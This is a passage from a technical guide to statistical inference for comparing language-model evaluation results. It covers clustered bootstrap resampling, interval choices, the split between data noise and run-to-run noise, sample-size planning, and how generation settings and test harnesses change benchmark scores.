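Resampling rows can understate the standard error if a case has several rows, even when each row contains both methods' scores. Suppose each row of the twelve-case table appears four times. The copies add no information and the mean difference is still 0.83, but resampling the 48 rows gives a standard error of 0.175, half the correct value. A's lead then looks like 4.8 standard errors instead of 2.4. Resampling the twelve case identifiers and taking all four copies of each drawn case gives the correct standard error of 0.350.

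Repeated runs, translations and lightly reworded questions produce rows that partly duplicate each other, but resampling rows treats each one as independent evidence.

### Percentile and BCa intervals

The pseudocode returns a percentile interval, which is the middle 95% of the saved values. For the twelve cases, an exact calculation over all possible draws gives 0.08 to 1.50. Because every score is a whole number, each resampled mean difference is a multiple of 1/12, so the limits can move only in steps of 0.083. The lower limit is also sensitive to simulation noise, because 2.53% of draws have a mean difference of 0.083 or less, just above the 2.5% cut-off. About four in ten runs of 10,000 repetitions would give a lower limit of 0.17 instead.

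The BCa interval, short for bias-corrected and accelerated, uses the same saved values but different percentiles. It replaces 2.5% and 97.5% with

Φ(z₀ + (z₀ + z)/(1 − a(z₀ + z)))

where z is −1.96 for the lower limit and +1.96 for the upper, and Φ turns a normal score into a probability. The bias correction, z₀, depends on the share of saved values below the observed mean difference and is zero if that share is exactly half. The acceleration, a, allows for a standard error that changes with the true value. For a mean, it comes from the skewness of the differences. If both are zero, the formula returns the original percentiles.

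In the running example, A's loss on case 07 gives the differences a longer left tail. Both z₀ and a are about −0.025, so the BCa interval uses the 1.7th and 96.6th percentiles and runs from 0.08 to 1.42. Its upper limit is one step lower than the percentile interval's, and its lower limit is unchanged.

This correction moves the interval towards the unusual loss. Hesterberg explains that if the population has a long tail, the sample may contain too few cases from it, so the interval should reach further towards the tail. The percentile interval has only about a third of the asymmetry it needs. SciPy also offers a "basic" interval, which reflects the percentile interval around the estimate and gives 0.17 to 1.58 here. Hesterberg advises against it because its asymmetry is in the wrong direction for skewed data.

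BCa is SciPy's default bootstrap interval. BCa returns no usable limits if every resample gives the same value, for example, when the two methods have identical scores on all cases.

### A bootstrap test centred on zero

A confidence interval and a significance test need different bootstrap distributions. For the interval, the saved values centre on the observed mean difference, 0.83. For a p-value, they should be distributed as if the true mean difference were zero. Analysts sometimes try to compute a p-value by counting how many ordinary resamples exceed the observed difference. About half the resamples do, whatever the data, so the count does not give a valid p-value.

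The usual bootstrap test subtracts 0.83 from all twelve differences, so that they average zero, and then resamples them. The p-value is the share of resamples with a mean at least 0.83 from zero. An exact calculation gives 0.024, compared with 0.044 from the t-test and 0.074 from the sign-flip test. The bootstrap p-value is the smallest because the shifted differences have the least spread. Their resampled mean has a standard deviation of 0.350, compared with 0.425 from flipping the signs of the original differences.

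Chandrahas includes this test in the evalci library and notes that it behaves like the sign-flip test in large samples. The two clearly differ with twelve cases. The library also prints a bootstrap interval next to the p-value from whichever test the user chooses, so for the running example it could report a sign-flip p-value of 0.074 next to an interval that excludes zero.

Hesterberg does not recommend shifting the data, because the resulting test is inaccurate for skewed populations and the shifted values may be impossible, such as negative times. A simple alternative is to reject the null hypothesis if a good confidence interval excludes zero.

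### Questions that share a passage

Many benchmarks have several questions about one passage or the same question in several languages. The program should draw each such group, called a cluster, as a whole. The only change to the pseudocode is that `ids` lists passages instead of questions, so drawing a passage includes all its questions and both methods' answers to them. If clusters differ in size, the number of questions varies between draws, and the program divides by the number drawn when it computes each mean.

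Miller gives a formula that does the same job for a mean difference. Let uₖ be the sum, over the cases in cluster k, of each paired difference minus the overall mean difference. Then

clustered standard error = √(Σuₖ²)/n

where n is the total number of cases. If the differences within a cluster tend to be high or low together, they reinforce each other in uₖ and the standard error grows. If they are unrelated, they mostly cancel. With one case per cluster, the formula gives 0.350 for the running example. With four copies of every case, each uₖ and n are four times as large, so the result is again 0.350.

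Miller used Anthropic models to measure how much clustering matters for single-model scores. In DROP and RACE-H, which test reading comprehension, each cluster is the set of questions about one passage. In MGSM, each cluster is one question with its translations.

| Benchmark | Questions | Clusters | Naive standard error | Clustered standard error | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 |
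| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 |

A ratio of 3.05 means that the 9,622 DROP questions are about as informative as 1,030 independent ones. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) uses a standard survey formula for this ratio, √(1 + (m − 1)ρ), where m is the number of questions per cluster and ρ is the correlation between scores in the same cluster. With the average cluster sizes in the table, the formula gives a ρ of roughly 0.1 for RACE-H, 0.3 for MGSM and 0.5 for DROP, which also has the largest clusters.

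In a paired comparison, ρ is the correlation between paired differences. It may well be smaller than the correlation between scores, because a hard passage lowers both methods' scores and part of that effect cancels in the difference. Miller's three ratios therefore show how large the problem can be, but an analyst should calculate the ratio for the differences.

### Choosing what to draw

When a benchmark has several layers of grouping, the program should resample the outermost group that could have been different. GSM-Symbolic, for example, contains many variants of each mathematics template, and templates at different difficulty levels come from the same 100 original questions. Resampling variants or templates would treat related problems as independent, so the program should use the original question as the identifier.

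If every version of a benchmark would have the same mix of subjects, the subjects are not clusters, and the program should keep that mix and draw questions within each subject. Qiu shows why this matters using MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems that divides into 35 combinations of subject and difficulty. Ordinary 95% intervals contained the true score 58% of the time when each simulated benchmark took all its problems from 12 randomly chosen combinations, and 99% of the time when every simulated benchmark had the same mix.

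Drawing cases within subjects brings back the small-sample problem, because the factor √((n − 1)/n) then depends on the number of cases in each subject. Hesterberg describes a British survey of welfare cheating with only two people in each group, where the bootstrap standard error would have been about 30% too small.

### When there are few clusters

The bootstrap learns how much clusters vary from the clusters in the sample, and a handful of them is not enough. Suppose the twelve cases come from four passages with three questions each:

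| Passage | Cases | Sum of differences |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 02, 05, 08 | +7 |
| 2 | 01, 04, 06 | +3 |
| 3 | 10, 11, 12 | +2 |
| 4 | 03, 07, 09 | −2 |

The clustered standard error is 0.534, up from 0.350. There are only 256 ordered ways to draw four passages with replacement, and the percentile interval runs from −0.25 to 1.92. A t interval on the four passage averages is nearly twice as wide, from −1.13 to 2.79. Unlike the percentile interval, it accounts for how imprecisely four averages estimate a standard deviation.

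Qiu tested the cluster bootstrap on real evaluation results by drawing many small benchmarks from a large pool and checking how often each interval contained the whole pool's score. This share, called coverage, should be 95%. The first four rows below use one model's answers to 100 GSM-Symbolic problems. The other rows use public results on 40 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of programming tasks from 12 software repositories.

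| Benchmark drawn | Coverage of the cluster bootstrap |
|---|---|
| 100 templates, 1 problem each | 98% |
| 50 templates, 2 problems each | 97% |
| 20 templates, 5 problems each | 93% |
| 10 templates, 10 problems each | 85% |
| 8 repositories, 5 tasks each | 91% |
| 4 repositories, 10 tasks each | 82% |
| 2 repositories, 20 tasks each | 53% |
| 1 repository, 40 tasks | 0% |

With one repository, every draw contains the same 40 tasks, so the interval has no width. An ordinary interval that ignores repositories had 83% coverage in that case, so ignoring clusters can be less harmful than resampling them when they are few and only weakly correlated. Ignoring them is worse when the correlation is strong, since the ordinary interval had only 51% coverage with ten templates.

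Qiu corrects the ordinary interval by estimating ρ from other data, such as earlier models' results on the same benchmark, and multiplying the interval's width by √(1 + (m − 1)ρ). For single-attempt accuracy on benchmarks drawn from few sources, this brought coverage to between 93% and 98%. Coverage was lower, at 76% with ten templates, for pass@16, the chance that at least one of 16 attempts succeeds. Qiu tested only single-model scores. For a paired comparison, the analyst would need to estimate ρ from the paired differences in earlier, similar comparisons.

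Economists often have few clusters too. *Cluster-Robust Inference* (2022), a guide to practice in that field, recommends also using the restricted wild cluster bootstrap in most cases. For a mean difference, its common form works much like the sign-flip test, except that it flips all the differences in a cluster together. With four passages as clusters, there are only 16 sign patterns, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 0.125 and a test of this kind cannot reach significance at the 5% level.

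### Small benchmarks

Percentile bootstrap intervals are too narrow when there are few cases, which is why Hesterberg calls the bootstrap's reputation as a method for small samples backward. The bootstrap standard error of a mean is √((n − 1)/n) times the usual one, and the intervals don't allow for having to estimate the standard deviation, as t intervals do. For ten normally distributed differences, an interval of 1.96 bootstrap standard errors on each side misses the true value 4.8% of the time in each direction instead of 2.5%, so its coverage is about 90%.

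The twelve cases show how much the choice of interval can matter.

| Interval | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| Paired t | 0.03 | 1.64 |
| 1.96 bootstrap standard errors | 0.15 | 1.52 |
| Percentile | 0.08 | 1.50 |
| BCa | 0.08 | 1.42 |
| Expanded percentile | 0.00 | 1.58 |
| Skewness-adjusted t | −0.06 | 1.55 |

Hesterberg suggested the last two intervals. The expanded percentile interval uses more extreme percentiles, here the 1.1st and 98.9th, to correct for the narrowness. The skewness-adjusted t interval shifts the ordinary t interval towards the longer tail. Both barely include zero. BCa has no correction for narrowness, so it gives the shortest interval in the table. Twelve cases are too few to estimate skewness well, so none of these intervals is clearly right.

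The central limit theorem (CLT) justifies intervals of ±1.96 standard errors when there are many cases. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) examined right-or-wrong scores on small benchmarks. They drew 100 true accuracies at random, simulated 200 benchmarks for each accuracy at sizes of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions, and measured the coverage of several intervals.

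For a single model, the CLT and bootstrap intervals both had coverage well below the intended level on small benchmarks. Even with 100 questions, the 95% CLT interval contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. Both intervals also have zero width when a model gets every question right, which happened with real results on a 2025 AIME exam of 15 problems. Likewise, if two models solve exactly the same problems, every paired difference is zero, and so are both ends of the bootstrap interval for the mean difference.

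The paired simulations gave each pair of models two random accuracies and a correlation that was usually positive. On small benchmarks, coverage was far below the intended level for all the non-Bayesian intervals, including the paired bootstrap. Pairing makes an interval more precise but does not correct its coverage.

### Bayesian alternatives

Bowyer and colleagues recommend Bayesian intervals instead. A Bayesian analysis starts with a prior, a distribution of plausible values before seeing the data, and updates it with the results. For one model, their prior treats every accuracy from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After s correct answers out of n, the updated distribution is Beta(1 + s, 1 + n − s), and the interval is its middle 95%. A model with 20 correct answers out of 20 gets an interval from 84% to 99.9%, whereas the bootstrap gives 100% to 100%.

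The paired version takes four steps:

1. Draw 10,000 candidate combinations of A's accuracy, B's accuracy and the correlation between them from the prior.
2. For each combination, calculate the probabilities that both models are right, only A is right, only B is right, and both are wrong.
3. Weight each combination by how probable it makes the observed counts of these four outcomes.
4. Redraw from the combinations according to their weights, and take the middle 95% of A's accuracy minus B's.

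In the simulations, these intervals had close to the intended coverage at every benchmark size. However, the simulations drew the true accuracies and correlations from the same distributions that the Bayesian method uses as its prior. A correctly computed Bayesian interval then has the right average coverage automatically, so the main results favour the Bayesian method by design.

The paper therefore also simulates cases where the prior is wrong. For a single model, the Bayesian intervals were sometimes too wide on small benchmarks, but their coverage was generally no lower than that of the CLT intervals. For two models, the paired CLT and Bayesian intervals had very similar coverage when the accuracies were exactly equal, and the Bayesian intervals did better when the accuracies differed. Switching methods may thus matter less for false positives than for estimating the size of a real gap.

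The comparison also disadvantages the standard formula by using 1.96 standard errors even with three questions. Bowyer and colleagues tried t intervals for two models tested separately and found better coverage, but dismissed them as useless because some were more than 1 wide. A difference between two accuracies can range from −1 to 1, so an interval more than 1 wide can still exclude some values.

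The paired Bayesian method applies only to right-or-wrong scores, so an evaluator with a few dozen graded scores, like those in the running example, would need a different model. The paired t interval is a reasonable default for such scores if the differences are not strongly skewed.

### Does a simple mean need the bootstrap?

Miller says evaluators commonly bootstrap the standard error of a mean, but considers this unnecessary unless the sampling scheme or the statistic is complicated. This is hard to dispute for the standard error, because the bootstrap adds only computing time and a slight downward bias. Hesterberg agrees that a t interval with a bootstrap standard error has no practical advantage for a mean.

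Bootstrapping a mean is more useful when the differences are skewed. Hesterberg calls a 95% interval reasonably accurate if it misses the true mean between 2.25% and 2.75% of the time on each side. For a strongly skewed population (skewness of 2), the t interval needs about 5,000 cases to meet this standard, the percentile bootstrap interval about 2,400, and the bootstrap t interval about 100. The bootstrap t calculates a t statistic for every resample and uses the percentiles of those statistics in place of a t table.

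The t interval looks much worse in these figures than in Urbano's simulations, where the t-test's false positive rate was close to 5% with 500 skewed differences. One reason is that Urbano counted errors in both directions together, so too many on one side could offset too few on the other, while Hesterberg counts each side separately. The number of cases the t interval needs also grows with the square of the skewness, so about 300 should be enough at a skewness of 0.5, the median among Urbano's pairs of search systems.

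The bootstrap is most useful for statistics other than the mean. A ratio of two averages, an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) or a weighted index over several tasks may need its own confidence interval formula, and deriving one for paired, clustered data is slow and easy to get wrong. With the bootstrap, the analyst only has to recalculate the statistic on each resample. *Contrastive Decoding for Synthetic Data Generation in Low-Resource Language Modeling* (2025) does this to compare ways of training small language models. It draws 1,000 resamples of the test examples, applies each one to all the methods, and calculates accuracy, perplexity or the share of variance explained, depending on the task. It averages over ten training runs per method but does not resample those runs, so its intervals reflect the choice of test examples but not the variation in training.

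The bootstrap is convenient but can be inaccurate. In the simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, bootstrap intervals for F1 scores were also too narrow on small benchmarks. Medians have a different problem, which is that resampled medians take few distinct values. The twelve differences have a median of 1 and only five distinct values, so nearly all resampled medians are 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5 or 2. Hesterberg warns that the bootstrap distribution of a median can look very different from the true one in small samples, though the percentile interval is often still acceptable.

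## Repeated runs of the same case

A's lead of 0.83 points comes from one run of each method on each case, so it is subject to both data noise and prediction noise. Repeated runs can separate the two. The calculations below assume that all runs use the same generation settings.

### Data variance and prediction variance

In Miller's model, a score is the method's long-run average on the case plus the random deviation of a single attempt. Let D be the difference between one run of A and one run of B on a randomly drawn case. The law of total variance splits the variance of D in two:

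Var(D) = Var(E[D | case]) + E[Var(D | case)]

E[D | case] is the difference between the two methods' long-run averages on a case. Its variance across cases is the data variance, ω². The last term is the prediction variance, which is the variance of D between runs of the same case, averaged over cases. Because the random deviations of A and B are unrelated, the prediction variance equals σ_A² + σ_B², the sum of the two methods' run-to-run variances.

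Averaging K independent runs divides a method's run-to-run variance by K. For n independent cases and K runs per case and method,

Var(mean difference) = (ω² + (σ_A² + σ_B²)/K)/n

Repeating each case more times reduces only prediction noise, so the standard error approaches √(ω²/n) rather than zero as the number of runs grows. Adding cases reduces both kinds of noise.

The split between run-to-run and question-to-question variance can differ between tasks with the same average score. NIST describes a group of models that scored roughly 83% on each of two reasoning tasks, one using word problems about small tables and the other asking whether arguments are logically valid. On the table task, the models answered each question more consistently across runs, but their accuracy varied more between questions. For right-or-wrong scores with accuracy p, a single model's total variance is p(1 − p),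 so at equal accuracy, lower variance between runs means higher variance between questions. Repeated runs would therefore help more on the logic task, where answers varied more from run to run.

### Average, subtract, then analyze

Suppose that A and B attempt the twelve cases a second time:

| Case | A, runs 1 and 2 | B, runs 1 and 2 | A's average | B's average | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
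| 01 | 3, 1 | 2, 2 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.0 |
| 02 | 5, 5 | 3, 4 | 5.0 | 3.5 | +1.5 |
| 03 | 3, 3 | 3, 2 | 3.0 | 2.5 | +0.5 |
| 04 | 5, 6 | 4, 3 | 5.5 | 3.5 | +2.0 |
| 05 | 8, 7 | 5, 6 | 7.5 | 5.5 | +2.0 |
| 06 | 6, 7 | 5, 7 | 6.5 | 6.0 | +0.5 |
| 07 | 4, 6 | 6, 6 | 5.0 | 6.0 | −1.0 |
| 08 | 9, 9 | 7, 6 | 9.0 | 6.5 | +2.5 |
| 09 | 7, 6 | 7, 7 | 6.5 | 7.0 | −0.5 |
| 10 | 9, 9 | 8, 7 | 9.0 | 7.5 | +1.5 |
| 11 | 10, 10 | 9, 8 | 10.0 | 8.5 | +1.5 |
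| 12 | 9, 9 | 9, 8 | 9.0 | 8.5 | +0.5 |

The analysis takes three steps:

1. Average each method's runs on each case.
2. Subtract B's average from A's.
3. Analyze the resulting differences, one per case, with a paired method.

The twelve differences have a mean of 0.92 and a variance of 1.17, so the standard error is √(1.17/12), or 0.313. The paired t-test gives a p-value of 0.014 and a 95% interval from 0.23 to 1.61. With the first run alone, the standard error was 0.366 and the p-value 0.044.

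This calculation doesn't use run numbers. A's first run has no special connection to B's first run, and any other matching within the case gives the same average difference. Averaging within each case first also gives every case equal weight. If some cases had five runs and others had one, an average over all rows would count each case with five runs five times as heavily.

Treating the 24 differences from the two runs as independent would instead give a standard error of 0.262, which is too small. Miller warns against this kind of pooling.

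Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, measured how much pooling repeated runs distorts the intervals for single-model scores. They ran 16 models five times on each of 99 programming problems. The interval from pooling each model's 495 results was typically about half as wide as it should be for conclusions about new problems. It was also about twice as wide as it should be for conclusions about those 99 problems, because pooling treats differences in difficulty between problems as noise between runs.

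Averaging repeated runs turns right-or-wrong scores into fractions, such as three correct answers out of five, so McNemar's test no longer applies. The paired t interval, the sign-flip test and the bootstrap all work on the averaged differences. If cases form clusters, the analyst averages within each case before applying the clustered formula.

### Estimating the two components

The standard error of 0.313 already includes both kinds of noise, as did the 0.366 from a single run. An analyst needs to estimate the two separately only when planning more runs or cases.

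With two runs of a case, the estimated run-to-run variance is half the squared difference between the two scores. For A, the squared differences add up to 12 over the 12 cases, so σ_A² = 12/(2 × 12) = 0.50. σ_B² is also 0.50, so the prediction variance is 0.50 + 0.50 = 1.00.

The variance of the averaged differences, 1.17, overstates the data variance because it still includes half of the prediction variance after averaging two runs. Subtracting that half, 0.50, gives a data variance ω² of 0.67. Wang found this correction essential on MATH-500. With five runs per question, the uncorrected estimate of the data variance had a typical error of about 70%, even with 2,000 resampled questions. Adding questions doesn't remove the bias, because it is the same on average for each question.

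These components predict how the standard error would change with more runs of the same twelve cases:

| Runs per case and method | Standard error |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.37 |
| 2 | 0.31 |
| 5 | 0.27 |
| 10 | 0.25 |
| Unlimited | 0.24 |

Adding a second run gives nearly half of the possible improvement. Twelve cases give only rough estimates of the components, so a real plan needs a larger pilot.

### Why the spread of benchmark scores is not enough

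Researchers often run the whole benchmark several times and report the standard deviation of the overall scores. Every run uses the same cases, so this standard deviation contains no data noise. It would be zero for a method that always gave the same answers, even on a benchmark of ten questions.

In the running example, the mean difference was 0.83 in the first run and 1.00 in the second. The standard error computed from these two means is 0.083, about a quarter of the correct 0.313. It is also a poor estimate of the standard error due to prediction noise, which is 0.204 by the case-level calculation.

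Overall scores give a poor estimate of prediction variance because they leave out the variation between runs on individual cases. Wang simulated 100 questions with five runs each and estimated the prediction variance both from the five overall scores and from the individual answers. The estimate from the overall scores had about 500 times the variance of the estimate from the individual answers.

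In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) tested coding agents in twelve configurations, running each configuration ten times on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. The gap between a configuration's best and worst runs ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, so a reported improvement of two or three points between single runs could easily be noise.

They recommend 36 runs per agent to detect a one-point improvement with 80% power (an 80% chance of a significant result), based on the median standard deviation between runs of 1.5 points. This calculation is right for those 500 tasks, but it leaves out the data noise that matters when generalizing to similar tasks. A difference between single runs of two such agents has a prediction standard error of about 2.1 points. If the data standard error were half that, the gap detectable with 36 runs per agent would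 be about 3 points, not 1. If it were a sixth, the gap would be about 1.4 points.

### Wang's measurements

Wang measured both kinds of noise for language models with an all-pairs design, calculating the variance of the paired difference for every pair of models on a benchmark instead of a separate error bar for each model. Where several answers per question were available, Wang split this variance into data and prediction components. The study used millions of answers, and its plots omit pairs whose scores are too far apart for the difference to be in doubt.

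The paper's main finding is that prediction noise usually exceeds data noise in paired comparisons. On MATH-500, the data standard error is typically less than half the prediction standard error. Pairing cancels most of the variation in question difficulty but none of the randomness in individual answers.

Zhou and colleagues seem to have found the opposite, but their figures are for one model's score, where all the variation in difficulty counts as data noise. Unlimited runs would narrow the interval for their median model by only 14%, and for the most variable one by 23%. On average, the models got the same result in all five runs on about 80% of the problems. The median ratio of prediction variance to data variance is 0.34. If two models both had this ratio and equal variances, prediction noise would exceed data noise in the paired comparison once the correlation between their long-run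 averages on each problem passed 0.66. Zhou and colleagues also used a fairly low temperature, which affects the balance between the two kinds of noise.

The second finding is the rule of thumb used earlier for the MMLU scores, that the paired standard error is usually close to the standard error of one model's score. This rule applies when each model answers each question once, and it is equivalent to a correlation of 0.5 between two equally accurate models. Wang explains it with a simple statistical model in which both AI models have the same chance u of answering a given question correctly. Across questions, u follows a Beta(p, 1 − p) distribution, where p is the overall accuracy, so the models answer many questions either nearly always correctly or nearly always incorrectly. The difference between two independent answers to one question has variance 2u(1 − u). The average of this variance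 over all questions is p(1 − p), which is also the variance of one model's score on a question.

The rule is only a rough guide for other kinds of comparison. In the running example, A's own standard error is 0.72, almost twice the paired value, because the two methods' scores are more strongly correlated than the rule implies.

For HumanEval, with accuracy near 50%, Wang gives these approximate figures:

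| Analysis | Standard error of the difference | Smallest significant gap |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one run | 6 points | 11 points |
| Unpaired, averaged runs | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, one run | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, averaged runs | 1–2 points | 2–4 points |

Pairing removes much of the data noise and averaging removes much of the prediction noise, so using both reduces noise far more than using either alone. The last column shows the observed gap needed for a p-value below 0.05. A true gap of that size would reach significance only about half the time. For 80% power, the true gap must be about 1.4 times as large, or roughly 3 to 6 points in the last row.

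Wang also uses SWE-bench Verified to compare two training runs that start from the same model. An unpaired analysis shows no meaningful difference between them. With one answer per task, the paired analysis gives a z-score (the difference divided by its standard error) of 1.7. Averaging each task's scores over five consecutive training checkpoints (saved versions of the model) raises the z-score to 3.5 and lowers the p-value from about 0.09 to 0.0005.

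This gain is close to what the variance formula predicts. The data standard error in this comparison is about a sixth of the prediction standard error, so five runs should raise the z-score by a factor of 2.1. However, successive checkpoints are slightly different models, so the result supports a difference over that stretch of training, not necessarily between the two final models.

All the measurements come from benchmarks that score correctness, and Wang did not adjust for clusters. On multiple-choice tests such as MMLU, models near chance level behave more like independent guessers than the rule of thumb implies.

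Averaging over runs also shows which method does better on a typical single attempt. By this measure, a model that is right 90% of the time on every question is clearly better than one that is right 60% of the time, but both approach 100% if users take a majority vote over many answers. If users can make many attempts and reliably check the answers, a model that solves every problem 10% of the time is more useful than one that always solves half the problems and never solves the rest, even though the first model's average is much lower. If users will combine several attempts, the evaluator should score the combined answer as a single run.

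### Sample size and detectable difference

The earlier formula for the number of cases, with an 80% chance of detecting a true difference δ, extends to repeated runs. Miller gives

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (ω² + σ_A²/K_A + σ_B²/K_B)/δ²

where K_A and K_B are the numbers of runs per case for each method. Kotawala describes Miller's formula as unpaired, but ω² already subtracts the covariance between the two methods.

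In Miller's first worked example, discussed earlier, detecting a three-point difference takes 969 questions, or 727 with the corrected ω² of 1/12. The example assumes no prediction noise, which is possible on some multiple-choice tests where the evaluator can use the probability the model gives to the correct answer instead of sampling an answer.

Most evaluations have prediction noise. If answers are scored right or wrong and the chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions, the run-to-run variance of each method averages 1/6. Detecting a three-point difference between the methods then takes about 3,630 questions if each method runs once per question, or about 1,020 if each runs ten times.

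The formula can be turned around to find the smallest difference that a given benchmark can detect:

δ = (1.96 + 0.84) × √((ω² + σ_A²/K_A + σ_B²/K_B)/n)

In Miller's second case, a benchmark has 198 questions and each method's run-to-run variance is 1/6. Going from one run to ten lowers the detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points. These figures use the uncorrected ω² of 1/9. With 1/12, the results are:

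| Questions | Runs per question and method | Detectable difference |
|---|---|---|
| 198 | 1 | 12.9 points |
| 198 | 10 | 6.8 points |
| 198 | Unlimited | 5.7 points |
| 1,980 | 1 | 4.1 points |

The second and fourth rows use the same number of runs, but spreading them over new questions is much more effective. No number of runs on the original 198 questions would be as effective.

An observed difference can be statistically significant even when the benchmark is too small to reliably detect a true difference of that size. For 80% power, the true difference must be about 2.8 standard errors, while an observed difference needs to be only 1.96 standard errors to be significant. In Kotawala's borderline HellaSwag comparison, reliably detecting a gap of the observed size would take about twice as many questions.

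### More cases or more runs

If only the total number of runs is limited, the best choice is one run per case on as many cases as possible. *Realized versus Population Reliability* (2026) proves this for a single score, and the same algebra works for a paired difference. With N runs per method spread over N/K cases, the variance is

(Kω² + σ_A² + σ_B²)/N

which increases with K. In the running example, two runs of twelve cases give a standard error of 0.31, while one run of 24 similar cases would give about 0.26. *Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents* (2026) derives the same rule for testing coding agents on variants of a task, with each run going to a new variant.

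Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, compared ways to use the same budget on MMLU. Asking each sampled question three times gave 1.6 to 2.4 times the error of a plan based on a small pilot study. That plan used new questions first and varied the prompt wording only when the questions ran out.

Wang's advice to average over runs is still useful because most evaluators work with a fixed benchmark. Once both methods have attempted every case, more runs are often the only practical way to make the comparison more precise.

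New cases can also be expensive to write and check. Let c be the cost of preparing a case, divided by the cost of running both methods on it once. The best number of runs is then

K = √(c × (σ_A² + σ_B²)/ω²)

rounded to a nearby whole number, with a minimum of one. With the variances from the running example and a case that costs ten times as much as running both methods once, the formula gives 3.9, or about four runs. For Wang's two training runs, where the prediction variance is about 36 times the data variance, it gives about 19.

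The exact number of runs per problem is seldom critical. Zhou and colleagues calculate that if the best number is about 16, using five widens the interval by only 1.3% on their benchmark. If the best number is 1.6, using five widens it by 9%. They recommend a pilot with two or three runs per problem to estimate the variances before deciding how to use the rest of the budget.

Even the pilot doesn't have to repeat every case. In *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation*, Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026) consider a model with five planned runs on each of 880 coding tasks, when only 1,100 of the 4,400 runs can be done. Their design runs every task once and a random 220 tasks a second time. If results rarely change on the repeated tasks, the unobserved runs probably wouldn't change the score much, so the interval around the score can be narrower. In 15 of 16 model configurations, this design gave narrower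 intervals on average than choosing 1,100 runs at random, with a median reduction of 30.6%. The intervals are for the score on the planned runs, not on new tasks, so they don't include data noise from the choice of the 880 tasks.

An evaluator can also save runs by leaving out cases on which the two methods will almost certainly agree. With right-or-wrong scores, cases of agreement do not affect McNemar's test, though they still count in the mean difference. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, recommend leaving out such cases when checking whether a compressed or faster version of a model has lost accuracy. Their selection method cut MMLU-Pro by almost half while keeping most of the questions on which the versions disagreed.

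## Why runs with different generation settings should not be pooled

Averaging repeated runs of a case works because the runs differ only by chance. If they also differ in temperature, output limit or prompt, the average mixes the effects of the method and the settings, and it can favour the wrong method. In the example below, method B passes more often than method A under each of two output limits, but pooling the runs puts A ahead by 25 points.

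### Settings that change scores

The description of the settings behind a label such as "S1" should cover at least these items:

| Item | What it controls | How it can change a score |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature | How random the choice of each word is | Makes unlikely answers more or less frequent |
| Output limit | The maximum length of a response | Can cut off the reasoning before the answer |
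| Reasoning effort | How long the model works before answering | Can help on hard cases |
| System prompt | Standing instructions to the model | Affects the approach and the answer format |
| Tools | Access to search, code execution and so on | Can turn a hard case into an easy one |
| Test harness | The software that presents the task and manages memory and tools | Determines what the model can remember between steps |
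| Model version | The exact model behind a product name | Providers can update a model without renaming it |
| Number of attempts | How many tries count as one result | The best of five tries usually beats a single try |
| Grader version | The rule or model that scores the answers | The same answer can get a different score |

The grader affects scoring rather than generation, but a change of grader halfway through an evaluation does the same damage.

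### How far scores move

Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, varied one setting at a time for small open models on three sets of mathematics problems. The largest changes in accuracy were:

| What changed | Largest change |
|---|---|
| Temperature, from 0 to 1 | 15 points |
| Top-p, which limits sampling to the likelier words | 8 points |
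| Computer cluster | 8 points |
| Evaluation software | 4.5 points |

Chance explains part of these figures. The AIME 2024 exam has only 30 problems, and the standard deviation of a model's accuracy across random seeds was typically about 5 points. An average over ten seeds has a standard error of 1.6 points, so the averages for eleven equally good settings would typically span about 5 points. The 15-point spread for temperature is well beyond that, but the 8-point spread for top-p could be mostly noise.

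Hochlehnert and colleagues also list the settings behind published AIME results for 21 models. Temperatures ranged from 0 to 0.7, output limits from 3,000 to 32,768 tokens (word fragments), and the number of runs from 1 to 64. Copying those scores into one table would mix differences in settings with differences between models. The developers of the Open-RS models had reported gains of 10–15% over the model they started from, but under a common set-up, Open-RS1 scored 28.9% on AIME 2024 and the original model 28.7%.

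Larger models are also sensitive to wording. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) altered benchmark questions without changing their meaning, for example by adding typos, extra spaces or quotation marks, or by paraphrasing. The worst typo or spacing change lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by an average of 6.5 points across six multiple-choice benchmarks, and lowered GPT-5's, with minimal reasoning, by 9.3 points. Among six open models, a single change of this kind altered the ranking in 63% of comparisons. Each version of a question was run only once, so these figures include any ordinary variation between runs.

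Prompt wording mattered much less in Messing's study of MMLU, where accuracy ranged only from 83.9% to 85.3% across four prompts. A fifth prompt left out the instruction to answer with a letter, and many responses hit the output limit before giving an answer. Scoring those responses as wrong would have raised the share of variance related to prompts from 2.7% to 70%. On a safety benchmark graded by language models, prompt wording contributed less than 0.5% of the variance, while the choice of grader contributed 43.8%. An evaluator can't assume that a setting with little effect on one benchmark will have little effect on another.

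The choice of harness can matter more than any of these. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based games that models must learn to play without instructions. Its standard harness lets a model carry forward notes that it chooses to keep. A second harness, the Provider Adapter, also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these scores for one model:

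| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

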